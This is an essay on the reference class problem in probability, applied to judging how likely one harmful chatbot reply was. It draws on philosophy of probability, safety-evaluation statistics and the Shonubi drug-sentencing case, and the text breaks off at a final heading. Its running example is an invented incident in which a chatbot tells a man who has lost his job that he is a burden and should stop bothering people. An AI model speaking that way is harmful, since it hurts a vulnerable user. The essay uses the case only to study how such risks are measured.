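# The reference class problem applied to single AI chatbot incidents

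## What it means to ask how likely one chatbot output was

The reference class problem is a difficulty in probability theory. Any event belongs to many groups of similar events, and an outcome can be common in one group and rare in another, so the probability someone assigns to the event depends on the group they compare it with. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular woman will die within the year can use the death rate among women her age or among people with her illness, and the two rates will differ. The group the insurer chooses is called the reference class. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot produces one harmful reply and people ask how likely that reply was.

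The example throughout is an invented incident. Over two hours and about sixty messages, a man tells a chatbot about losing his job. He writes that he feels like a burden on his family. The chatbot, whose replies have been patient until then, answers that he is right, that he wastes everyone's time and that he should stop bothering people. He posts a screenshot. The company that runs the chatbot calls the reply extremely rare, which can be true even though a journalist who has the whole conversation reruns it a few dozen times and gets another hostile reply.

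### How the same conversation can end differently

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) represents the possible replies to a fixed input as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, each leaf is a complete reply, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probability of a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful leaves. Nobody can list all the leaves of a real model's tree, so testers usually estimate the sum by running the model many times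 and counting the harmful replies.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, works this through for three candidate words:

| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
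|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The words keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature, but the least likely one is about twelve times as probable at the highest setting as at the lowest. Raising the temperature likewise makes a hostile phrase that ranks low at some point in the conversation more probable, and lowering it makes the phrase less probable. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory makes the reply repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that, in practice, commercial services still return varying results at that setting.

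Outsiders cannot always choose the temperature. The programming tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester who must use the fixed value at least avoids the mistake of replaying an incident at a lower temperature than the user's.

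### The replay rate and the class rate

The model's full input, x, consists of the company's hidden instructions, any stored memory about the man, the conversation so far and his last message. The replay rate, p(x), is the probability that the model, run on x, produces a reply that counts as harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a query, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. All three terms describe a propensity, which is a system's tendency under stated conditions, and here those conditions are as narrow as possible.

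Suppose investigators run the man's full input 400 times and get 12 hostile replies. The estimated replay rate is 3%. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval is roughly 1.7% to 5.2%, and another 400 runs might well give 2% or 4%.

An exact replay is hard to arrange because some models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can become part of the input for later turns. According to Anthropic, reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If any other account sends it back, the interface drops it before the model sees it, and the request still succeeds. An investigator who replayed such a conversation from an unlinked account would get a normal-looking reply, but the model would have received a different input from the original.

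For a class with many inputs in it, the rate is an average:

R = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here R is the class rate and w(x) is the weight of input x, with the weights adding up to 1. Choosing a class means choosing both the inputs and their weights, but people who argue over a rate often settle only the inputs. Suppose the class is ten paraphrases of the man's last message, each with the same history before it, and one has a replay rate of 10% while the other nine have a rate of zero. With these inputs and replay rates fixed, the class rate still depends on the weights. If the weights are equal, it is 1%. If half of the people who say this sort of thing use the dangerous wording, that wording has a weight of 0.5 and the class rate is 5%. If one in a hundred use it, the class rate is 0.1%.

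Developers face the same problem when they test a model before release. Jones and colleagues note that an evaluation can miss failures when its distribution of queries differs from the distribution in deployment, which is the mix that real users send.

### Five rates for one reply

Five ways of counting the man's case give these figures, all of them invented:

| Class | Inputs and weights | Rate of hostile replies |
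|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | His full input, with all the weight | 12 of 400, or 3% |
| Paraphrases, history kept | Rewordings of his last message, with equal weights | 1% |
| Last message, no history | That message alone in a new conversation, with all the weight | 0 of 2,000 |
| The topic | All conversations about losing a job, as often as they occur | 1 in 5,000 |
| The whole product | All conversations, as often as they occur | 1 in 2 million |

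The figure for exact replay is 60,000 times the figure for the whole product, yet each is correct for its own class. Better measurement would reduce the error in each figure but not the gaps between them. Philosophers dispute whether any of these figures is the probability of the man's reply itself, rather than a frequency in some group that includes it.

The last two rows are the same finding. If conversations about losing a job make up 0.25% of all conversations, and the hostile reply occurs nowhere else, then the rate for the whole product is 0.0025 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 2 million. For every conversation about a lost job, the wider class adds 399 about recipes, spreadsheets and everything else, none of which could have produced the harm. A company can lower this rate without changing the model by attracting more people who want recipes.

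The first row fits with them too. Suppose that every hostile reply came from a conversation that had reached a point as bad as the man's, and that each such conversation had a 3% chance of going wrong there. These conversations would then make up 1 in 150 of those on the topic, and 1 in 60,000 of all conversations. So one system's hostile replies can be "extremely rare" overall, mostly because users seldom get to that point, and still happen "3% of the time" once they do.

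Unlike the other rows, the middle row describes a class that does not contain the incident, because the man sent his message after two hours of conversation, not at the start of a new chat. The same words give very different results with and without that history, so the history is a large part of the explanation. This is the easiest test to run, since anyone can paste one message into a new chat, and that makes it easy to mistake for a replay of the incident.

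The table also changes units. The first three rows count replies and the last two count conversations, each of which gives the model many chances to go wrong. If the average conversation has ten replies, and a harmful conversation has one harmful reply, then 1 in 5,000 conversations is 1 in 50,000 replies. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which unit is in the denominator.

### Which outputs count as the same harm

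All five figures also depend on the outcome criterion, the rule for deciding whether a new reply counts as "the same" as the one in the screenshot. The rule could count only the identical sentence, any hostile reply, or any reply that breaks the company's policy. Suppose that of the 400 replays, none repeats the original wording, 12 are hostile and 40 break the policy, most of them by giving bad advice in a friendly tone. The replay rate is then 0%, 3% or 10%, depending on the rule. Requiring identical wording is close to useless for long replies, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a 90% chance of being chosen, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, even though every token was the most likely choice at its step.

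Jones and colleagues faced this choice when they studied requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telling keyword given the words before it, and the probability that a freely sampled reply contained the keyword anywhere. The first two take little computation. The third is closer to what they wanted to know, but it requires repeated sampling. The second measure gave higher probabilities than the first, and it applies to an attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply, which an ordinary chatbot user may be unable to do.

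Written criteria contain many small decisions of this sort. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) reprints the instructions for the classifier in HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour. Under those rules, a harmful reply still counts if it comes with warnings, but replies that only discuss the behaviour do not count, nor do vague or very short instances. A two-word insult to the man might well pass as harmless. Angell and colleagues used a judge model that grades replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have raised their rates or left them unchanged.

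For very rare harms, the judge's mistakes matter more than the cut-off. If 2 million conversations included one real case, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 2,000 false alarms. The 3% figure from exact replay avoids this problem because a person can read 400 replies.

### What zero harmful replies can establish

The true probability could be above zero even though the table shows 0 of 2,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They were addressing surgeons,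 many of whom were then claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations.

For 2,000 clean runs the bound is 0.15%, or about 1 in 667. That is far below 3%, so the finding about the history stands. But it is also more than seven times the rate for the topic as a whole, so it doesn't show that the message on its own is safer than the average conversation about losing a job. Lowering the bound to 1 in 2 million would take 6 million clean runs. If an engineer replays the man's full input only 50 times and sees nothing wrong, the bound is 6%. With a true rate of 3%, all 50 replays would be clean more than one time in five, so a failure to reproduce the output is compatible with the journalist's result.

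The rule assumes independent trials from the class in question. Two thousand runs spread over twenty paraphrases are only twenty draws from the class of paraphrases. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings can shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a twenty-first wording may behave quite differently. Narrow classes also leave less data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups by age and sex. If 100 of 2,000 clean conversations came from teenagers, the bound for teenagers would be 3%, twenty times the bound for the whole group, even though nothing indicated that they were in more danger.

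An upper bound is also a poor estimate. If a chatbot received a million such messages a day, someone who took the 0.15% bound as the actual rate would predict 1,500 hostile replies daily, even though the test produced none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using a bound this way. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the next calculation.

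### Who needs the number

An investigator who wants to know why the man got that reply needs the exact replay, and then the variations that change one thing at a time. Even one hostile reply among the 400 would show that the system can produce one, which is enough for some purposes. A court may want to know whether the company should have foreseen the harm, and for that question the relevant group is people in the man's situation rather than the average user.

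The developer has to plan for tomorrow's traffic, so the right rate to use is the one for the whole product. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2 million means about five hostile replies a day. If the average were one a day, the chance of at least one on a given day would be only about 63%.

Members of the public who see the screenshot mostly want to know how likely such an output is for themselves, or for a relative who talks to a chatbot late at night. The company's figure of 1 in 2 million is an average over all its conversations. For a relative who has just lost a job, even the topic rate is 400 times as high.

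## Why philosophers doubt that a single event has one probability

All five figures for the man's conversation concern one reply, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether any such figure belongs to the event itself. The English logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented fifty-year-old named John Smith. Eight out of ten men of fifty live another eleven years, so Smith's chance of reaching 61 looks like 80%. But Smith also has tuberculosis, and a smaller share of people with tuberculosis live that long. Both proportions can be correct, and Smith belongs to both groups.

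In another version, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 thirty-year-old men survive the next year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. He saw no logical ground for preferring one of these groups. Every person has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which places him in another class, and the choice between these classes has to rest on something other than logic.

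Venn thought the difficulty was mild when the classes are nested, because he expected their figures to differ only moderately. But the chatbot's figures for nested classes range from 3% to 1 in 2 million.

### Reichenbach's rule and its two failures

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under this rule, an insurer with good records on fifty-year-old men with tuberculosis would use those rather than the figures for all fifty-year-old men. Venn had described much the same practice, in which people drop one attribute after another to get more cases and stop when the extra cases no longer make up for the worse match.

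The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither is narrower. Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. These figures don't settle whether Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go, because they are compatible with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there and also with nearly all of them recovering. Most people would guess that Smith's illness matters more than his nationality, but that guess relies on medical knowledge that isn't in either table. Venn noted that an insurance office could price policies from either table and come out right in the long run, at least until customers saw both tables and described themselves in whichever way was cheaper. But being right on average over many customers doesn't help Smith decide about his own case.

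*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people who attended paid. The crowd included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we consider him as a member of the whole crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the crowd, since both of the other groups are inside it, but gives no way to choose between scouts and Canadians.

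These counts happen to settle the matter. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so someone who paid must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person in both, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return. This sort of arithmetic is worth doing before arguing about classes, although a chatbot company's records will seldom settle a question this way.

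The American philosopher Henry Kyburg made the choice of reference class depend on what someone knows. In his theory, Alfred is a random member of a class only relative to a body of knowledge, and when a wide class conflicts with a narrower one inside it, the narrower one is used. Where a conflict remains, later versions of the theory give an interval that covers the competing figures, here from 10% to 33%. Two investigators with different records can then reach different intervals for Alfred without either making a mistake.

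Reichenbach's rule also fails when narrowing the class leaves no data. Roth and Tolbert describe an insurer who wants to know whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer insists on past customers identical to Alice, it will find none. It has to allow some differences, and the death rate it gets depends on which ones it allows. The rule also doesn't specify how much data is enough to be "reliable". If a clerk finds another box of records, the narrowest usable class may change, and Alice's probability may change with it, although nothing about Alice has changed.

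### Salmon's homogeneous class

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, wanted a class that would be the right one whatever anybody knew. Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, calls a class A homogeneous with respect to an outcome B if no property C divides it into parts with different rates of B. A class fails if there is some permissible C for which

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

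The ten paraphrases of the man's message fail the test because one wording was dangerous and the other nine were not. A class passes only if it can't be divided like this even in principle, including in ways nobody has thought of.

Whether a class is homogeneous depends on which properties count as "permissible." If C could be any property, it could be the outcome itself. Tosses of a fair coin would then divide into those that land heads and those that don't, with rates of 1 and 0. Only classes in which every member has the outcome, or none does, would count as homogeneous, and Salmon called those cases trivial. He needed restrictions that would rule out such divisions without ruling out real discoveries of relevant properties.

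Salmon gives the example of a magic penny. Whenever it is tossed before a spin of a certain roulette wheel, the ball lands on red after heads and on black after tails. If such a penny existed, the spins would not be homogeneous, because the tosses would divide them into spins that land on red and spins that land on black. Salmon therefore allowed divisions based on other events, as long as those events come before the outcome and their description doesn't logically include it. The description "a forecast of a storm that comes true" fails the second condition because it includes the storm's occurrence.

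Even these conditions allow some odd cases, such as the edition of a town's newspaper printed the day before a fatal accident. A reader can identify that edition only by waiting for a later one to report the accident and then counting back. Salmon wanted to exclude such cases too, without appealing to what anybody could know at the time.

Even if he succeeded, no finite amount of data or computation could confirm that a class is homogeneous because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, homogeneity is a requirement on every possible division of the class. An investigator can show that a class is not homogeneous by finding a division that matters, but failing to find one shows only that the divisions tried so far don't matter.

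### Hájek's argument that other theories have the same problem

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that, like the theory that probabilities are frequencies, the other main theories of probability have versions of this problem, unless they avoid it by being too uninformative.

On the classical theory, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. This probability depends on how someone divides the cases. In a well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and nothing else is known about them. The chance that a cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely.

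In the logical theory, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence. Rudolf Carnap, the theory's best-known defender in the twentieth century, told people to use all the evidence they have. Under this rule, an investigator with the whole conversation and a reader with only the screenshot would get different values. The choice of language for describing the evidence can also change the value.

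Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no reference class is needed. A company spokesman can believe that the chance was one in a billion, and a journalist can believe that it was one in two. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory" theories. They leave it unclear why probability should guide what people do. A subjectivist can add that beliefs ought to match known frequencies, but then has to say which frequencies.

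He then separated two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event is, given that it seems to have several, and the epistemological problem is which of them a person should rely on. He thought that treating every probability as conditional could dissolve the metaphysical problem. Asking for the probability of the hostile reply would be like asking how far away a town is without saying from where. On this view, the reply has one probability given the full input and another given only the topic, but it has no unconditional probability.

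Textbooks usually go the other way. They start with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind as a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities, and chatbots provide a simple reason to do so. If nobody ever sends a particular input, its probability in the deployment distribution is zero, and the ratio formula gives zero divided by zero. Yet an engineer can still enter that input, run the model 400 times and measure a replay rate.

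Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem remains. Someone deciding whether to let a relative who was recently laid off use the chatbot has several correct conditional probabilities and still has to choose one to act on.

### Propensity theories and the conditions to be repeated

The propensity theory looks like the best hope for assigning a probability to a single chatbot reply, because it attributes probability to the system that produced the event rather than to a group of events. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reports that Karl Popper turned to it because frequency theories could not make sense of short sequences. Suppose someone slips three throws of a fair die into a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time. About a quarter of all the throws are sixes, but the chance of a six on each fair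 throw is surely a sixth. Popper's solution was to count only throws made under the same generating conditions, even if no one ever makes enough of them to measure a frequency.

For the chatbot, Popper's generating conditions would include the model, the settings and the full input. Höltgen observes that any such list is an idealisation that leaves out background details, such as the name of the croupier at a casino table. Someone therefore has to choose which conditions to list, and this choice replaces the choice of reference class.

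James Fetzer, an American philosopher, used causes to decide which conditions belong on the list. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer, 1977) distinguishes features that help to predict an event from features that help to explain it. Suppose that hostile replies are more common at 3 a.m. because people who write at that hour are more often in distress. If nothing in the full input indicates the time, the hour helps to predict a hostile reply but has no effect on the reply. On Fetzer's account, the conditions for the man's case are all those that were causally relevant on that occasion, so replays must keep the sixty messages but can vary the hour.

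Donald Gillies assigned propensities to repeatable conditions. Over many repetitions, the frequencies come out close to the propensity. On this view, a 3% replay rate is a property of the full input run on this model, and "conversations about losing a job on this product" can have its own propensity. Gillies did not think that a single outcome inherits an objective probability from either. His theory thus avoids the metaphysical problem, but it doesn't answer the question people had about the screenshot, which concerned a single case.

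*The propensity theory* (2007) later returned to causes. It claims to solve the reference class problem by combining propensities with a version of Judea Pearl's method, which represents causes as a network and is used to work out what would happen if someone set one of them by hand. A replay is easy to describe in these terms because the tester sets the input and lets the random draws run as usual, but setting the input and not the draws is still the tester's choice.

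### Exact rerunning as the best case for an exception

Nobody can rerun John Smith's life from age 50 to see how often he reaches 61. But anyone who has saved the man's entire conversation with the chatbot can run it through the same model a thousand times, which seems to remove each of the difficulties described so far.

Every class of inputs that contains the man's conversation also contains all exact replays of it, so no rival class overlaps the class of replays only in part. Venn said that a separate calculation for consumptive Englishmen would replace the other two tables, and the replays provide the equivalent calculation for the man. Narrowing the class to exact replays doesn't leave it empty, because it can have as many members as someone is willing to pay for. No feature of the input can divide it further, because every member has the same input. If any of the five figures is the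 probability of the reply, it is the 3%. This assumes that the replays are faithful, and later evidence on repeated sampling shows that this is hard to arrange.

The random draws are the trouble. Software normally makes them with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. With the same full input, the same seed and identical arithmetic, the model writes the same reply every time. Write h(x, s) for the result of running input x with seed s, counting 1 for a hostile reply and 0 for any other. If there are N possible seeds, all equally likely, then

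p(x) = (1/N) · Σ h(x, s)

The replay rate, like the class rate, is an average of 0s and 1s. It weights all seeds equally, counting 1 for each seed that turns the man's conversation hostile and 0 for each that doesn't. Given the seed the software actually used, the hostile reply was certain.

Adding the seed narrows the class of exact replays further. Reichenbach's rule favours this, because a single run then provides all the statistics needed. The seed is also a magic penny in Salmon's sense, since it comes before the reply and can be described without mentioning hostility, and it divides the class into trivial parts. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, had already discussed an argument that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones, and the seed gives that argument a concrete example. On Fetzer's account, the seed also belongs on the list because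 it helped to cause the reply. Anyone who quotes the 3% has left out something relevant and should be able to say why.

A good reason is that knowing a seed led to a hostile reply in this conversation doesn't help anyone predict what the same seed would do with a different message. Neither the man nor the company chose seed 41 with the conversation in mind. The sixty messages of history could help with prediction, because similar histories may well produce similar replies. Höltgen similarly argues that dice seem to have objective probabilities because extra information hardly ever improves anyone's predictions. But in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that did improve predictions in roulette.

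This reason holds only if the software draws a fresh seed for each reply. If a fault made the service use one seed for everybody, anyone who sent the man's full input would get the same hostile reply, and an investigator who replayed it with random seeds would report a 3% chance of a reply that the service gave every time.

Another possible defence is that the seed didn't exist yet. *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* defines homogeneity relative to a time and treats Salmon's absolute version as a limiting case. If the software took a seed from physical noise after the man pressed "send", then no seed existed to divide the class when he pressed it. But if the generator had been running on the server since the morning, the dividing fact already existed. On this defence, the probability of the reply would depend on a detail of server engineering that has nothing to do with how the chatbot treats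 people, so the practical reason is the better one.

At temperature zero, there is no random seed to leave out of the conditions, so the replay rate is in theory 0% or 100%. Commercial services still show some variation at this setting, but the same objection applies because the variation has causes in the computation. Adding those causes to the conditions would again give a probability of 0 or 1.

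One reply is that 100% is a good answer, since a probability can be 0 or 1, and an investigator who learns that the system always responds to this input with an insult has learned something important. But the uncertainty then shifts to which inputs the system receives. When every p(x) is 0 or 1, the class rate is the total weight of the inputs that produce a bad response.

Exact reruns can distinguish between two chatbots that have the same class rate. If 1,000 people in nearly the man's position each worded things slightly differently, a chatbot that draws its tokens at random might have a 3% replay rate for every one of them. Another chatbot, running at temperature zero, might insult 30 of them every time and the other 970 never. Both would have a class rate of 3%. Someone insulted by the first chatbot would have a 97% chance of getting a better reply by rerunning the conversation, while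 someone insulted by the second would have no chance.

A defender who still wants a chance strictly between 0 and 1 at temperature zero has to derive it from the prompt neighbourhood, a set of inputs close to the original. People often explain the chance of heads for a deterministic coin in the same way. Tiny changes in the toss change the result, and almost any realistic spread of tosses gives about half heads. Nobody has a similar guarantee for chatbots. Given the differences Angell and colleagues found between rewordings, two reasonable ways of weighting them may give very different rates. This reply to the temperature-zero objection therefore requires choosing a reference class, which exact rerunning was supposed to avoid.

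The remaining objection is that the 3%, even if correct, is irrelevant. It measures how likely the chatbot is to do this again in the same conversation, but many people who saw the screenshot want to know how the chatbot treats people like this man. A company could block this one conversation and bring its replay rate to zero without changing how the model responds to anyone else who feels like a burden.

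The best response is that every wider rate is a weighted average of replay rates. A class's rate R therefore can't be lower than the contribution of any one conversation in it: R ≥ w(x) · p(x), where w(x) is the conversation's share of the class and p(x) is its replay rate. But a conversation of sixty messages will almost certainly never recur word for word. If it is one of a day's 10 million conversations, its guaranteed contribution is 3 in a billion, which is too small to be useful. The investigator also needs replay rates for other people's conversations and some way of weighting them, so the objection succeeds on this point. Rerunning the exact conversation is very good for explaining the man's reply but weak as a forecast for people like him, much as Fetzer's distinction would suggest.

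### Höltgen's argument that the problem is not a real one

Höltgen argues in a September 2026 preprint that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone chooses which facts about the situation to keep, then applies a model that turns those facts into a number. When Angelina Jolie's doctors gave her an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably treated her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Höltgen thinks there was no true figure for better doctors to discover, and that Jolie was right to regard the 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on the doctors' method.

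Höltgen goes further than Hájek. Hájek supposed that there could be a definite probability that Smith will reach 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty. Höltgen replies that two mortality tables could describe exactly that group and still give different figures, so choosing a reference class isn't enough to determine the probability.

If no prediction is the true one, what makes one better than another? Höltgen's answer is calibration. A set of predictions p₁, …, p_d is calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that actually happen:

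Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The invented figures for the man's chatbot show how this works. Take a day with 10 million conversations, 25,000 of them about losing a job, and five hostile replies, all in those 25,000. A forecaster who gives every conversation a chance of 1 in 2 million predicts five in total, which is right. Another gives the job-loss conversations 1 in 5,000 and the others zero, and also predicts five. On the job-loss conversations alone, however, the product-wide forecaster predicts 0.0125 hostile replies and the topic forecaster predicts five. Only the topic forecaster is calibrated on both sets.

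The difference can change a decision. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on each set of outcomes with equal stakes, then a policy's total expected benefit equals its total actual benefit. Suppose that having a person check a conversation costs 1 unit, that a hostile reply does 10,000 units of harm, and that a check always prevents it. The product-wide forecaster expects each check to save 0.005 units and would check no conversations. The topic forecaster expects each check of a job-loss conversation to save 2 units and would check them all, spending 25,000 units to prevent 50,000 units of harm. Whoever makes this decision needs predictions that are calibrated on the conversations the policy treats differently, and doesn't need to know the true probability of any one reply.

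Roth and Tolbert partly support this. When two models give very different predictions for many people, those people form a reference class. By counting what happens to them, we can show that at least one model is wrong and learn how to correct it. The company and its critics could settle a dispute about thousands of conversations this way. But Roth and Tolbert hold that statistical tools can't do the same for one individual, so they regard the original problem as unsolved.

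The calibration test is of little use to an investigator with one incident. The man's reply is a set with a single member, and the event happened, so the only prediction calibrated on that set is 100%. The investigator can test the 3% on replays, but only after deciding that replays are the set that matters. Höltgen advises choosing a method that can be expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. This advice doesn't settle the disagreement between the company and the journalist, which is about whether those sets should be replays, people who have lost their jobs or all users. For a few decisions with grave consequences, Höltgen admits that calibration is too much to hope for and suggests being more averse to risk.

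Past calibration is also weak evidence about rare harms. Höltgen gives a bound on how often a random sample will misrepresent the average error in a larger set of predictions. If the error in the larger set is 0.2, at most about one in ten samples of 200 will show an error below 0.05. To detect an error of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, the same bound requires about 150 million conversations. Sharper methods for rare events need far fewer, but the company would still need many more conversations than one incident provides, all collected while the model and its user population stayed the same.

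The argument does not cover how to choose the outcome criterion. Höltgen notes that someone has to decide how much rain counts as rain, and that this involves value judgements, but sets that decision aside as separate from the choice of prediction method. In the man's 400 replays, changing the outcome criterion alone moved the rate from 0% to 10%.

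## How courts and statisticians have tried to choose the comparison group

A judge who has to set a prison sentence must pick a comparison group even if philosophers can't justify the choice. Charles Shonubi, a heroin courier, was sentenced three times for the same offence between 1992 and 1997 because a New York trial judge and the federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, disagreed about which comparisons the law allowed.

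### What Shonubi carried on seven earlier trips

Shonubi landed at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on 10 December 1991, having flown from Lagos by way of Amsterdam. An X-ray showed objects in his digestive tract, and over two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist chose four balloons at random, averaged the weight of their heroin and multiplied by 103 to get 427.4 grams, according to the appeals court's second opinion in the case, *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997). A jury convicted Shonubi of importing the heroin and possessing it with intent to distribute.

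Federal sentencing guidelines also required the judge to count drugs from related smuggling, even if prosecutors had not charged it. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips since September 1990. Nobody knew how much he had carried on them, so Weinstein assumed that every load matched the last one, for an eight-trip total of 8 × 427.4 = 3,419.2 grams. The guidelines set 78 to 97 months for the last load alone and 151 to 188 months for anything between 3 and 10 kilograms. Weinstein imposed 151 months.

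In 1993 the appeals court accepted that the earlier trips belonged to the same course of smuggling, but it rejected the multiplication and required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. Weinstein then held a long hearing. The government's statistician had records of 117 Nigerians whom officers had arrested at the airport with swallowed heroin over the same period. Their average load was 432.1 grams. He had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random and add them up, repeated this 100,000 times, and concluded that there was a 75% chance that Shonubi's earlier trips came to more than 2,712.6 grams.

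Weinstein appointed a panel of experts, who thought that couriers learn to swallow more with practice. They therefore set Shonubi's first load at the smallest amount that any of the 117 couriers had carried and assumed that his loads rose to 427.4 grams on the eighth trip. In his own model, Weinstein multiplied a low estimate of each trip's load by the probability that the trip involved heroin, which he set at 65% for the first trip and raised to 99% for the last.

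| Assumption | Heroin on all eight trips |
|---|---|
| Every load matched the last | 3,419 g |
| Earlier loads resembled those of the 117 couriers | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g |
| Loads rose in equal steps from the lightest courier's | 1,930 g |
| The same, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's model, all eight trips | 2,110 g |
| Weinstein's model, only trips at least 95% likely to involve heroin | 752 g |

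The choice between Shonubi's own last load and the other couriers' average hardly mattered, since the two differed by less than 5 grams. Most of the spread comes from whether his early trips resembled his late ones, and records of single arrests couldn't show how any courier's loads changed over time. Weinstein settled on a total between 1 and 3 kilograms. That amount carried a shorter sentence, but the appeals court had also ordered an increase because Shonubi lied at his trial. The range was therefore 151 to 188 months again, and Weinstein again imposed 151.

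The appeals court threw out this sentence too. Newman conceded that the arrest records arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but said they concerned what 117 other people had done, when the court had asked for evidence of what Shonubi had done. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was itself an extrapolation, from four balloons to 103. Newman answered that Shonubi had never objected to that extrapolation, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that it was based on his own balloons.

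Michael Finkelstein, the defence's statistician, had pointed to how the balloons were chosen rather than whose they were. The chemist picked four at random, so they were likely to resemble the rest. Nobody picked the earlier trips or the other couriers at random, and whatever brought them into the records could also be related to how much heroin they involved. The 117 other couriers were in the records because officers had caught them, but officers had missed all seven of Shonubi's earlier trips. If heavy loads are easier to detect, the 117 loads are too heavy to represent the ones he carried on those trips.

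Once the sentence was based only on the 427.4 grams and the increase for perjury, the range fell to 97 to 121 months, and Shonubi got 97 months. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, thought the shorter sentence was just but disagreed with the reasoning behind it. Federal rules define evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters more or less probable, and they contain no category of "specific" evidence. Newman defended the requirement for specific evidence on the grounds that the guidelines punished uncharged smuggling as severely as smuggling proven to a jury. The case is therefore weak support for the idea that statistics about a group can never bear on one of its members.

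The Second Circuit has since allowed some extrapolation. In *United States v. Persaud*, it accepted an estimate for an unseized drug shipment because the trial judge had compared its weight with the weights of seized shipments. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), it required either specific evidence of quantity or evidence from which a jury could logically extrapolate, and cited the four balloons with approval.

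Exact replays of the man's conversation with the chatbot are much like the four balloons, because the tester draws them at random from the thing in dispute. Other users' conversations are more like the 117 couriers. But if the chatbot's maker were the defendant, Newman's objection about other people's acts would be much weaker, since the same product wrote all the replies. Finkelstein's objection would still apply, because conversations that users chose to post online are a selected sample, as the couriers were.

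### Whether any class was the right one for him

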